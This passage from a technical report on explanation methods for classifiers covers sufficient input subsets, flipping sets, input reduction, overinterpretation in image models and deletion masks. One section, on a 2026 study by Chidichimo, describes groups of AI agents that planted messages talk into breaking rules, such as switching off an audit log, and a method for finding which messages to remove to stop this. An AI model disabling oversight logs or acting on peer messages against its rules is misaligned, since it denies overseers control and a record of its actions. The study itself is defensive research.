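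Covert and colleagues also prove that if this kind of training removes units at random and the model learns perfectly, the model's output for an incomplete input equals the average under conditional sampling. Removing "hot" from "hot air balloons" would hardly change such a model's output, because it would have learned to predict without the word. The low importance would at least come from the classifier itself and not from a second model that fills the gap. But the classifier would be using the rest of the sentence to make up for the missing word, which it may not need to do when the word is there.

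Many testers can't retrain the model they have to explain. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation than retraining and adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model. If z is the list of raw class scores for an incomplete input, MCal replaces it with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's original prediction for the complete one. For a problem with m classes, the correction has only m² + m parameters, and the fitting problem is convex, so standard methods find the best correction of this form. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate.

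They tested MCal on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a tree-based model. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. Built-in support for missing values did not guarantee a fair test, since the tree-based model's own method of handling them made the bias worse on two of the tables.

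Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after removal, and treats any shift as a fault. But some shift is legitimate when most of the input is gone, since even a perfect doctor who saw only blank scans would give the most common diagnosis every time. The correction also pulls the model's prediction on every incomplete input towards the original answer, which could make a set of units look more sufficient than it was for the uncorrected model. An explanation produced this way describes the corrected model, so it doesn't describe the system in use if the lender or hospital runs the model without the correction.

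## Removing the least important inputs while the prediction holds

To find out what was enough for a prediction, a tester needs a small sufficient set. Since there are usually too many sets to check them all, most testers use a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back:

1. Run the model on the full input and record the prediction and the score.
2. Remove each remaining unit in turn, run the model without it, and put it back.
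3. Permanently remove the unit whose absence left the score highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains until nothing is left.
5. Look back over the sets along this path and keep the smallest one that still passes the threshold.

The search can handle redundancy because it scores the remaining units again after every removal. In the either-word spam filter, "free" and "prize" each have a leave-one-out importance of 0. A tester who scored the words once and deleted everything with zero importance would delete both and lose the spam prediction. With re-scoring, the importance of "prize" rises to 0.8 once "free" is removed, so the search keeps it. Which of the two words is kept depends only on how the program breaks the tie.

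A greedy search can miss the smallest set. In the review "good, not bad", removing "good" leaves the score at 0.9, while removing "not" or "bad" lowers it to 0.1. The search therefore removes "good" first and ends with {not, bad}, although {good} alone would have been enough.

### The cost of the search and two ways to improve it

For a text of 20 words, the first round takes 20 runs of the model, the second takes 19, and so on down to 1. The total is 210 runs, while testing every subset would take 1,048,576. For n units the total is n(n + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the length. A text of 200 words needs 20,100 runs, and a small image of 784 pixels needs 307,720. The runs within a round don't depend on one another, so a tester with enough hardware can do them in parallel.

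Gradients reduce the computation needed in each round. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, e, and the gradient, g, measures how fast the score changes as those numbers change. Their dot product e·g, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word at once, so a 20-word text needs about 20 such pairs of passes instead of 210 runs. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks to zero, and computing it requires access to the model's internals.

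Beam search uses more computation to find smaller sets. It keeps several partly reduced inputs at each step instead of one, so a removal that looks second-best now can still lead to a smaller set later. But a wider beam doesn't help if the search discards every input that changes the prediction. In the sentiment classifier, the search can reach {good} only through {good, not} or {good, bad}, and both change the prediction.

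### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied this kind of search to text and called it input reduction. They expected the remaining words to be the important ones and to match those that leave-one-out scores highlight. They used the gradient shortcut to choose which words to remove, and report that it chose the same words as running the model without each word. Their beam search considered the five least important words at each step, and fewer as the sentence got shorter. Unlike the procedure above, it stopped when no further removal would preserve the prediction.

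They tested one model on each of three tasks, and in each task they shortened only one part of the input:

- In SQuAD, the model reads a paragraph and a question and picks out the words in the paragraph that answer it. Feng and colleagues shortened the question and required exactly the same answer.
- In SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the second sentence.
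- In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. They shortened the question.

The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA, with every prediction unchanged. The models also stayed confident. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still understand the reduced texts, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. On SQuAD, human performance fell from 80.58 to 31.72 F1, a score that gives credit for words shared with the correct answer. On VQA, accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. Workers also compared each reduced text with one made by deleting words at random to the same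 length, and they preferred each kind about half the time.

The SNLI results were less uniform. Accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% for entailment pairs, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% for neutral pairs. That is probably because "neutral" is a natural answer when the second sentence contains too little to judge.

#### The "Broncos" path

One SQuAD example shows the point at which the input loses its meaning as words are removed. The paragraph describes where two American football teams prepared for a game, the Panthers at San Jose State's practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model gives one probability for where the answer starts in the paragraph and another for where it ends. It answered "Stanford University" at every step of the removal.

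| Word removed | Question that remains | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
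| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Once "Broncos" is removed, a person can no longer answer, because nothing left in the question identifies the team. But "Broncos" was the first word removed because it was the least important to the model, whose confidence didn't fall much until "Where" was removed. In the paragraph, only the sentence about the Broncos uses "practiced" as a verb followed by a place, so the model may have matched "where" and "practice" to that sentence without needing the team's name.

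The three words at the end of the path and "did" in the Tesla example were enough only when combined with the complete paragraph. If a paragraph contains one obvious thing to ask about, a model can often find the answer with almost none of the question.

#### Overconfidence and shifting importance

Feng and colleagues blame two properties of the models, one of which is overconfidence. Training rewarded the models for giving high probability to the correct label on complete examples, but didn't teach them to be unsure about an input that supports no label. Overfitting late in training doesn't seem to be the cause, because copies of the SQuAD model saved at every earlier stage of training gave similar results.

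The importance of the remaining words can also change sharply after each removal. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the search had removed only "QuickBooks". So you can't tell from a heat map of the original question which words will survive. This explains how leave-one-out scores can look reasonable while the remaining words look like nonsense.

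A word's importance can change as other words are removed even when the model works as intended, as in the either-word filter. Importances stay fixed only in a model that adds up a separate contribution from each word.

#### Entropy fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues then tried to teach the models to be unsure about the reduced texts. They ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the results. Then they trained each model further to maximise

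Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum is over ordinary examples x with correct labels y, and rewards the model for predicting those labels. The second is over the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. The constant λ balances the two sums and was 0.001 or 0.0001, depending on the task.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
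|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy before (%) | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Model accuracy after (%) | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Mean reduced length before (words) | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Mean reduced length after (words) | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

Fine-tuning the model on texts reduced in this way hardly changed its accuracy on complete inputs, and the reduced texts got longer. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, instead of to "did". Human performance on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61 F1 on SQuAD and from 40.60% to 51.85% on VQA, but it fell slightly on neutral SNLI pairs. Fine-tuning on texts shortened at random to the same lengths didn't make the reduced texts longer, so the improvement depended on using texts that had been reduced while the model's prediction held.

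These results show that the model had learned to be less confident on fragments, but not that it used the complete question any differently. Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training does the opposite, rewarding a model for keeping the original label when most of the tokens are missing. Sufficient sets should therefore be smaller after Counterfactual Training and larger after entropy fine-tuning, even if both models treat complete inputs the same way.

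### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) made the search more systematic in *What made you do this?*. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of units that keeps the score at or above a threshold τ when average values replace everything else. The tester chooses τ, and a higher value requires stronger evidence. The paper uses 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.85 for the predicted aroma rating of beer reviews.

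Other researchers define the threshold as a fraction of the original score. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires 90% of that score when the rest of the image is blurred. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to relative thresholds because the original class may no longer score highest. If the original score is 0.3, a set passes at 0.27 even if another class scores 0.6. They instead require the original class to score highest, but this rule can accept sets on which the model has very little confidence.

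#### Why the search doesn't stop at the first failure

The method of Carter and colleagues starts with backward selection, which removes the least important remaining unit, one at a time, until the input is blank. It then restores units in reverse order, starting with the one removed last, and stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold τ.

Stopping the first time the score falls below the threshold would be quicker, but the score can recover as more inputs are removed. For an image of a handwritten 9, the score first fell below the threshold of 0.7 while many pixels were still in place, then climbed back to 0.704 with fewer pixels left. Stopping at the first failure would have produced an unnecessarily large set.

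#### Collecting several sets

An input can contain more than one sufficient set, so after finding one, the method replaces its units with average values and searches the rest. It repeats this until the prediction from the remaining units falls below τ. Finding k sets among p units takes on the order of p²k model runs.

For the models from the start of this report, the method returns {free} and {prize} as separate sets for the either-word filter, and the single set {free, prize} for the both-words filter. For "good, not bad", the first search finds {not, bad}. Only "good" remains for the second search, which finds that it is sufficient too, so the collection includes the smallest sufficient set, which the first search missed.

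The sets in a collection never share a unit, which keeps the list short but can leave out other sufficient sets. Suppose a model needs any two of three words. Each of the three pairs is sufficient, but after the method sets one pair aside, only one word remains and the search ends. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* instead uses beam search to find as many minimal sets as possible for each image.

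#### What the two propositions guarantee

Carter and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that removing any single unit from a reported set drops the score below τ, and that the set is the smallest passing one on the path that produced it. The next set on the path came from removing the least damaging unit, and its score fell below τ, so removing any other single unit would have done the same.

A set from which no single unit can be removed isn't necessarily subset-minimal, because removing two units at once might still work. If the sentiment classifier scored "not bad" at only 0.2 and its other scores stayed the same, the search would still remove "good" first, since 0.2 is the best score available, and every later set on the path would fail. The search would then return all three words. None of them can be removed alone, but "good" by itself scores 0.9. This can't happen in a monotonic model.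 If some smaller part of the set were sufficient, it would stay sufficient after all but one of the other units were restored, so at least one unit could have been removed alone.

By Proposition 2, removing all the sets in the collection together brings the score below τ, as long as the collection doesn't cover the whole input. If τ is the decision threshold, all the reported units together therefore form a flipping set, though it can be much larger than necessary. In the original sentiment classifier, the collection covers all three words, although removing "not" alone changes the prediction.

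#### Why some decisions get no explanation

If the blank input already reaches τ, the method returns nothing. A spam filter probably classifies a blank email as legitimate, so the method would find no sufficient subset for any email the filter classifies as legitimate. Carter and colleagues consider this reasonable, because it is hard to say which part of an input was responsible for a decision the model makes by default. The method is therefore better suited to explaining why a filter flagged an email than why it let one through. A tester can still explain a default decision by raising τ above the blank input's score, but the result then explains why the model was unusually confident, not why it made that decision.

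#### Evidence that the sets can be meaningful

The clearest results came from biology. Carter and colleagues trained a network on each of 422 datasets of DNA sequences to predict whether a particular protein binds to a sequence. Biologists already know the short patterns, or motifs, that many of these proteins recognise. The sufficient subsets matched these motifs better than the inputs selected by the other methods they tried, including LIME and removing one input at a time.

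The comparison on beer reviews also supports re-scoring. The other methods often failed to preserve the prediction when limited to the same number of words as the greedy search, and they needed considerably more words when allowed to add them until the prediction held. Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some reviews, but those sentences alone were often not enough for the model to give its positive rating.

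### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to image classifiers. They used "overinterpretation" for cases in which parts of an image that mean nothing to people strongly support a model's prediction of a class.

They started with three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in backward selection and set the rest to zero. The networks classified these sparse images almost as accurately as the full ones. ResNet18's accuracy, for example, was 94.76% on the sparse images and 95.17% on the full ones. On average, the networks were slightly more confident on the sparse images than on the full ones. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the sparse images got 19.2%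 right, where guessing would give 10%.

Testing pixels one by one is too slow for larger images, so Carter and colleagues used a gradient to rank all the pixels and removed a batch at a time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of the image to stay at least 90% confident. The remaining pixels were often near the edges and outside the main object. For a pizza, they came mostly from the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they came from the sky.

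The search algorithm influences which pixels remain, so their exact locations need careful interpretation. Carter and colleagues traced one CIFAR-10 network's apparent reliance on the bottom edge of the image to the way their program broke ties. Their two search algorithms also found different sets of pixels for the same network. Each set was enough to keep the prediction, but a map of one set doesn't show which parts of the image the network relies on.

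#### Are the pixels real evidence?

Carter and colleagues argue that the sparse pixels contain genuine statistical patterns. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training image and tested them on the selected pixels of new images. ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as with complete images. With a random 5% of pixels, it reached only 51.27%. Networks of one type could also learn from pixels selected using a network of another type.

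The search chose pixels that kept the original network confident in the class it had predicted, so the positions of the remaining pixels depend on that class. This weakens the experiment, because a new network could learn to recognise the class partly from those positions, even if the colours there carried little information. Random pixels avoid this problem, and the result for them shows that 5% of an image does contain real evidence about its class, but not enough for 95% accuracy.

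Results from networks trained on full images give another reason for caution. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% on those pixels. The second network should have done much better if the pixels held the evidence that any good classifier would use.

Carter and colleagues also found that the sufficient sets grew when they either averaged the outputs of several networks or hid a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing. For ResNet18, hiding pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.17% to 94.15% but raised it on artificially corrupted images from 75.08% to 80.35%.

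#### Newer image models

Small sufficient sets also exist for networks newer than those of 2020. Kelly and colleagues tested 15 classifiers, some with over a billion parameters, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their tool, ReX, masks combinations of large regions, splits the useful regions into smaller ones and ranks the pixels by how often they help preserve the class. It then restores pixels in that order until the original class returns.

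The largest models needed the smallest share of the image to keep their predictions. EVA Giant needed about 5% on average, while the Inception models needed about 24%. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets of pixels may be a sign of overfitting. They also point out that almost every image in the test was unlike the training data, so a small set may mean that the model is robust to blanked-out pixels. The accuracy figures fit this second explanation better, since EVA Giant classified 89.4% of the labelled images correctly and Inception V3 only 80.0%.

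Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image area. The two studies used different models, thresholds and search methods, so the size of a set is not yet a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

### Greedy removal on language models

Long inputs to language models also contain many tokens that can be removed without changing the output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) removed tokens one at a time from ordinary prompts for Pythia-6.9B, as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. The prompts averaged 39.3 tokens, and more than 99.5% of them could be shortened, by an average of 23.8 tokens.

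The search works on newer and larger models too. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses delta debugging, which programmers developed to shrink an input that crashes a program. It tries keeping or dropping large chunks of text, then moves to smaller chunks when that fails. As in Proposition 1, no single piece of the final text can be removed without changing the prediction.

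They applied the search to one worked example of 1,749 characters, which showed models how to turn programming instructions into logical formulas. Six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters had to reproduce their original output on two test cases both times they were asked. The search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% in a run with Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% in a run with Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, though Mistral-Small-24B tolerated less than the two smallest.

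Labels and logical expressions survived more often than notes about how the instructions related to each other. The search shows that the surviving parts were enough for two test cases. Alfageeh and colleagues go too far in calling them causally necessary, because removing text in a different order might have left different parts. The shortened examples transferred only partly to other models. With randomness turned off, those models produced usable output in 22 of 30 combinations and matched their original output perfectly in 8.

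Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied greedy removal to the reasoning that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write before answering. At each step, they removed the token whose absence left the highest likelihood, then re-scored the rest. They stopped at a chosen length, not when the answer changed. In school mathematics problems, equations and symbols were removed much later than pronouns and other references. A weaker model trained on this shortened reasoning did better than one trained on reasoning shortened to the same length by other methods.

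The choice of score helps explain why these remainders look sensible. Singh and Hakkani-Tür mostly measured the likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer together, which penalises text the model is unlikely to write. When they measured only the likelihood of the answer, the preference for particular kinds of token weakened. Feng and colleagues' search had no such penalty, so it could leave only the word "did".

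### A fault in the model or a product of the test?

When the remaining inputs make no sense, the model may be relying on the wrong evidence, or the search may have happened upon a combination of inputs the model never learned to handle. The experiments support each explanation in different cases.

The accident explanation is based on how extensive the search is. At every step, the search picks the input on which the model is most confident, and for an image it may choose among hundreds of thousands of candidates. Some will score highly by chance, just as a few people in a large crowd will guess ten coin tosses in a row. Carter and colleagues distinguish their sparse images from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model, because the remaining pixels are unmodified. But the search also decides which 95% of the pixels to set to zero, which gives it a great deal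 of control over the image. The same networks scored about 10%, no better than guessing, when the remaining pixels were chosen at random, so their confidence was specific to the images the search had selected.

However, accidents can't explain all of these results. The search recovered known DNA motifs even though it replaced most of each sequence with the code for an unknown base, which the networks had never seen in training. Feng and colleagues also gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a different type of network that had played no part in the search, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Both networks had probably learned the same shortcuts from SNLI, whose second sentences are known to contain clues to the label.

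Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar result when they trained models on incomplete inputs. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, they report that BERT kept more than 90% of its performance on tasks such as code search with 80% of the text masked. They call this overinterpretation, but because they trained the models on masked text, the result mainly shows how much information the remaining text contained. A model trained on complete text might not rely on the same fragments.

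People's confusion about the remaining input is weak evidence that the model is at fault. People can't read a protein's binding site from a DNA sequence either, and the sentences they marked in beer reviews were often not enough for the model. A model may also make a reasonable inference from very little. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave reasoning models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. The models' written reasoning showed that they sometimes inferred the missing question. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on partial input is not always a flaw. The model that answered "did" may have done something similar with the paragraph about Tesla, but it wrote no reasoning that could confirm this.

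The first steps of a reduction path are often the most useful because the input is still close to ordinary text. If the answer stays the same when only "Broncos" is missing, that already suggests that the model ignores the team's name. By the time only "Where did practice Super?" remains, the input is so odd that the model's response may mean little. A tester can check whether the model ignores the name by asking a complete question about where the Panthers practised. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it ignores the name even when the question is complete. If it answers "San Jose State", it does use the name when another team is mentioned, and the reduced question showed only what it answers when no team is named.

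## Removing the most important inputs until the prediction changes

To find out what a prediction depended on, a tester needs a small set of inputs whose removal changes the prediction. The way to start looking that takes the least computation is to remove one input, run the model, put the input back and move on to the next.

### One patch or one word at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier used the object in a picture or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and ran the classifier at each position, a technique called occlusion. They mapped how the probability of the correct class and the most probable class changed with the square's position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's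 face. With the ball still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

Looking at a network's internal activity would have given different answers. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The map also depends on the square's size and fill. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions raised the score, perhaps because they contained evidence for a competing class. A plain grey square can itself add a feature to the picture, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that fills the square with random pixels to reduce this risk.

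*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) describes erasing single words from film reviews. A word's importance score is the change in the loss on the correct label divided by the original loss, which makes scores hard to compare. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the loss rises by about 103 times its original value. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 raises it by only 3.5 times. A very high score, such as the 104 for "masterpiece" in one of the networks, may therefore mainly reflect the network's high initial confidence.

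Erasing some words made the network more accurate. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where a usually negative word is part of a compliment. Li and colleagues used such words to find out what caused the network's errors.

Newer language models can react even more strongly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), removing one token from a question sometimes made a model's accuracy collapse completely. On a question that a model usually got wrong, removing any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The paper interprets these results as a sign that the models exploit superficial patterns. That is a reasonable explanation for the improvements, but a collapse is weaker evidence for it if the removed token was a number needed for the answer.

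Removing a single input can also change nothing. Pham and colleagues removed each word in turn from "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age," and the classifier still classified the sentence as positive with a confidence of 1.0 every time. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of classifiers for US Supreme Court opinions, reports the same limit in its own method. The method scores each word alone before building lists of words to drop, so it can't find words that change a classification only when removed together.

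### Greedy removal

A greedy search for a flipping set proceeds in rounds like the search for a sufficient set, but each round removes the unit whose absence leaves the score lowest. The search stops when the prediction changes. The tester then tries putting each removed unit back, and leaves it in if the prediction stays changed.

Re-scoring after each removal matters here too. Suppose the either-word spam filter flags a 20-word email that starts with "free" and ends with "prize", and the program breaks ties in favour of the earlier word. A tester who ranks the words once and removes them in that order has to delete all 20 before the prediction changes. With re-scoring, "prize" ranks first once "free" is gone, so the prediction changes after two removals.

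It was luck that the search broke the tie by choosing "free". If the email had started with "hello", the search would have removed "hello" first. Re-scoring can't detect that words are redundant until one of them is gone. The final check would then put "hello" back, because it didn't need to be removed.

Redundant units also distort one-time rankings when the goal is to choose units to keep. *Greedy PIG* (2023) proves that integrated gradients, a method that scores all features at once, gives identical copies of a feature equal scores. The copies can then fill the top of the ranking and displace other features. If the tester keeps one copy and recomputes, the other copies' scores drop to zero. In a search for a flipping set, re-scoring instead raises the score of the last remaining copy.

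If a model adds up a contribution from each word, the words need to be ranked only once. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an algorithm that Martens and Provost published in 2014 for explaining document classifications. For a linear model, the algorithm ranks words by their value multiplied by their weight, then removes them from the top of the list until the class changes. This removes the fewest words needed to change the class.

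The both-words filter is easy for a different reason. When a classifier requires several words to be present, removing any one of them is enough to change the prediction. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) adds that when the units are individual occurrences of words, the tester must remove every occurrence of the chosen word. The smallest set that changes the prediction is therefore all the occurrences of the required word that appears least often.

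### Searching through combinations

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, extended the 2014 algorithm to images and kept its name, SEDC. The image version divides the picture into segments and removes each one on its own. If no single removal changes the class, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the score most and removes it together with each of the other segments in turn. It keeps the scores of earlier combinations, so it can return to a smaller one that now looks more promising. It stops when removing a combination changes the class.

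For a picture of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments, SEDC found that replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the prediction to "French bulldog". The search took at least 73 runs of the model. The two breeds have similar eyes, which most people would probably have picked instead of the nose. Other ways of dividing the picture and replacing the segments also identified the nose.

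Vermeire and Martens then checked whether the flipping sets SEDC had found for 100 cat pictures contained smaller flipping sets. They found none for 96 pictures and a smaller set for two. For the other two, SEDC's sets had 16 and 23 segments, and checking all their subsets took more than the 15 seconds allowed.

They also took the same number of top-ranked segments from LIME and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Removing those segments changed the class 48.7% of the time for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC succeeds every time by construction, so the comparison favors it. Still, the results show that a person who assumes that removing the top-ranked inputs will change the prediction will often be wrong.

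A variant of SEDC looks for segments whose removal changes the prediction to a particular class. Engineers can use it on misclassified pictures to learn why the model did not predict the correct class. The variant reached the correct class within 15 seconds for 86% of 2,121 misclassified pictures. Many of the failures were pictures of a computer mouse on a desk, which the model had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". Both labels were arguably right, and the search had to remove most of the picture before the model would predict "mouse".

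#### Messages between AI agents

The same search works on units much larger than words. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that exchange messages before one of them decides whether to break a rule, for example by switching off an audit log. It looks for the fewest messages whose removal would stop the violation, using the log-odds of the forbidden action against the permitted one as the score.

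The search starts with every message removed, then goes through them one at a time, putting each back unless that would restore too much support for the forbidden action. This takes roughly one run per message, far fewer than a greedy search that re-scores everything would need. The program then shortlists up to eight messages and tests every combination of them. It reports the smallest combination whose removal takes away at least 70% of the support the messages had added.

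The second stage is necessary because the first can return more inputs than needed if the model isn't monotonic. For example, when the classifier is given "good, not bad", the first stage starts with all three words removed. Restoring "good" brings back the positive rating, so "good" stays removed. Restoring "not" doesn't, so "not" stays restored. Restoring "bad" next to "not" brings the rating back again, so "bad" stays removed too. The search ends with the flipping set {good, bad}, although removing "bad" alone would have been enough.

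Chidichimo planted messages supporting a violation in simulated conversations, then removed the selected messages and asked the agent to decide again. Across 1,670 conversations, the violation rate fell from 93% to 6%. Removing only the message with the highest leave-one-out importance left the rate at 45%. The difference was largest when three messages each supported the violation independently. In those conversations, removing the strongest message left the rate at 99%, while removing the selected set left it at 10%.

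In another test, agents had accepted a false claim that a colleague was travelling all week. When asked again with the full conversation, they gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the strongest message lowered this to 50%, and removing the selected set lowered it to 2%. However, the selected sets contained about half of the messages (8.2 of 16.8 on average), and removing the same number at random lowered the rate to 41%.

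A strong language model can find good sets of messages to remove just by reading the conversation. For violations that arose without planted messages, removing the messages chosen by either Chidichimo's search or GPT-6 Astra left a violation rate of 9%. The search removed 2.7 messages on average and Astra removed 5.4, but the agents then did their legitimate task correctly 89% of the time with Astra's choice and 79% with the search's. When Chidichimo asked Astra for the smallest set, it chose 2.8 messages on average, and the violation rate was 16%.

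Removing inputs can change a decision without correcting it. In a social deduction game, the selected removals lowered votes against a particular innocent player from 89% to 39%, but 63% of all the new votes still went to innocent players. Removing the support for correct votes disrupted those votes too, because a flipping set contains whatever supported the decision, good or bad.

### Learning which words to erase

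Li and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid a new search for every text by training a second network to choose the words. If e is the text, D the set of erased words and L the classifier's label, the problem is to

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e).

They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The second network takes the classifier's internal representation of each word and outputs a probability of erasing that word. The program uses these probabilities to choose randomly whether to erase each word, then runs the classifier, which never changes, on the words that remain.

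The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, so changing the label by erasing two words earns 0.5, and by erasing ten earns 0.1. This gives a strong incentive to erase one word rather than two, but little incentive to erase ten rather than eleven, because those rewards differ by only about 0.009.

The program also subtracts a penalty, γ, each time it switches between keeping and erasing within a sentence. Erasing the phrase "too high" from the middle of a sentence subtracts 2γ, while erasing two nonadjacent words there subtracts 4γ. The penalty makes the erased text easier to read, but the result may no longer be the smallest set of words that changes the prediction when erased.

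Li and colleagues applied this to hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which average 120 words and rate aspects such as service and location from 1 to 5. To stop the classifier from judging every aspect by the overall tone, they chose reviews in which one aspect's rating differed most from the others. The program tended to erase phrases about the relevant aspect. When the classifier was a standard recurrent network rather than a memory network, the program had to erase more words and sometimes deleted remarks about other aspects.

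The evidence consists mostly of a few highlighted reviews, with no figures for how often the label changed or how close the erased sets came to the smallest possible. Li and colleagues concluded that the memory network was more interpretable than the recurrent network, but it also predicted more room ratings correctly, 39.4% against 29.8%. Erasures that look arbitrary may accurately reflect a classifier that often guesses. Since any change of label earns the reward, a change from four stars to five counts as much as a change from four to one.

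### A deletion mask for images

An image has too many pixels for most of these searches. Fong and Vedaldi made the problem continuous, so that a program can follow the gradient and adjust the whole picture at once. Their mask m gives each location u a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original and 0 replaces it completely. For the deletion game, the program minimises

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ), m))].

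Here x₀ is the image, Φ applies the mask, f_c is the score for the original class and E is an average over random shifts τ.

| Part | What it measures | Effect on the mask |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ | total amount deleted | keeps the deleted region small |
| λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β | differences between neighbouring mask values | discourages sharp, intricate shapes |
| E over τ | average score when the image moves slightly under the mask | rules out masks that work only in one exact position |
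| Φ | the image with masked areas blurred | removes detail without adding hard edges |

The constant λ₁ controls the penalty for deletion. Fong and Vedaldi set it to 0.0001, so, leaving smoothness aside, deleting one more cell of the mask improves the objective only if it lowers the class score by more than 0.0001. They set β to 3 in the smoothness penalty, so sudden jumps add much more to it than gradual changes. One jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 unit, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01 in total.

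The random shift is between zero and three pixels. The mask also has only 28 × 28 cells, which the program enlarges to cover the image, so it can't show fine detail. The optimisation takes 300 steps. It starts with the smallest central circle that, when blurred, lowers the score 99% as much as blurring the whole image would.

For the preservation game, the basic objective is to minimise

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

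The penalty now applies to what the mask keeps, and because of the minus sign, a higher class score improves the objective. Both games produce a mask with intermediate values, so the tester still has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a set of pixels and then run the model on that set.

For one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask surprisingly covered a spoon more than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by covering each object by hand, and covering the spoon did lower the score more. They suggest that the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars.

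The size of such a region depends on λ₁, which has no natural value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* avoids having to choose λ₁ by fixing the area, for example at 10% of the picture, and finding the best smooth mask of that size. Repeating this for several areas shows how much of the picture is needed to reach a given score.

### Masks that add evidence

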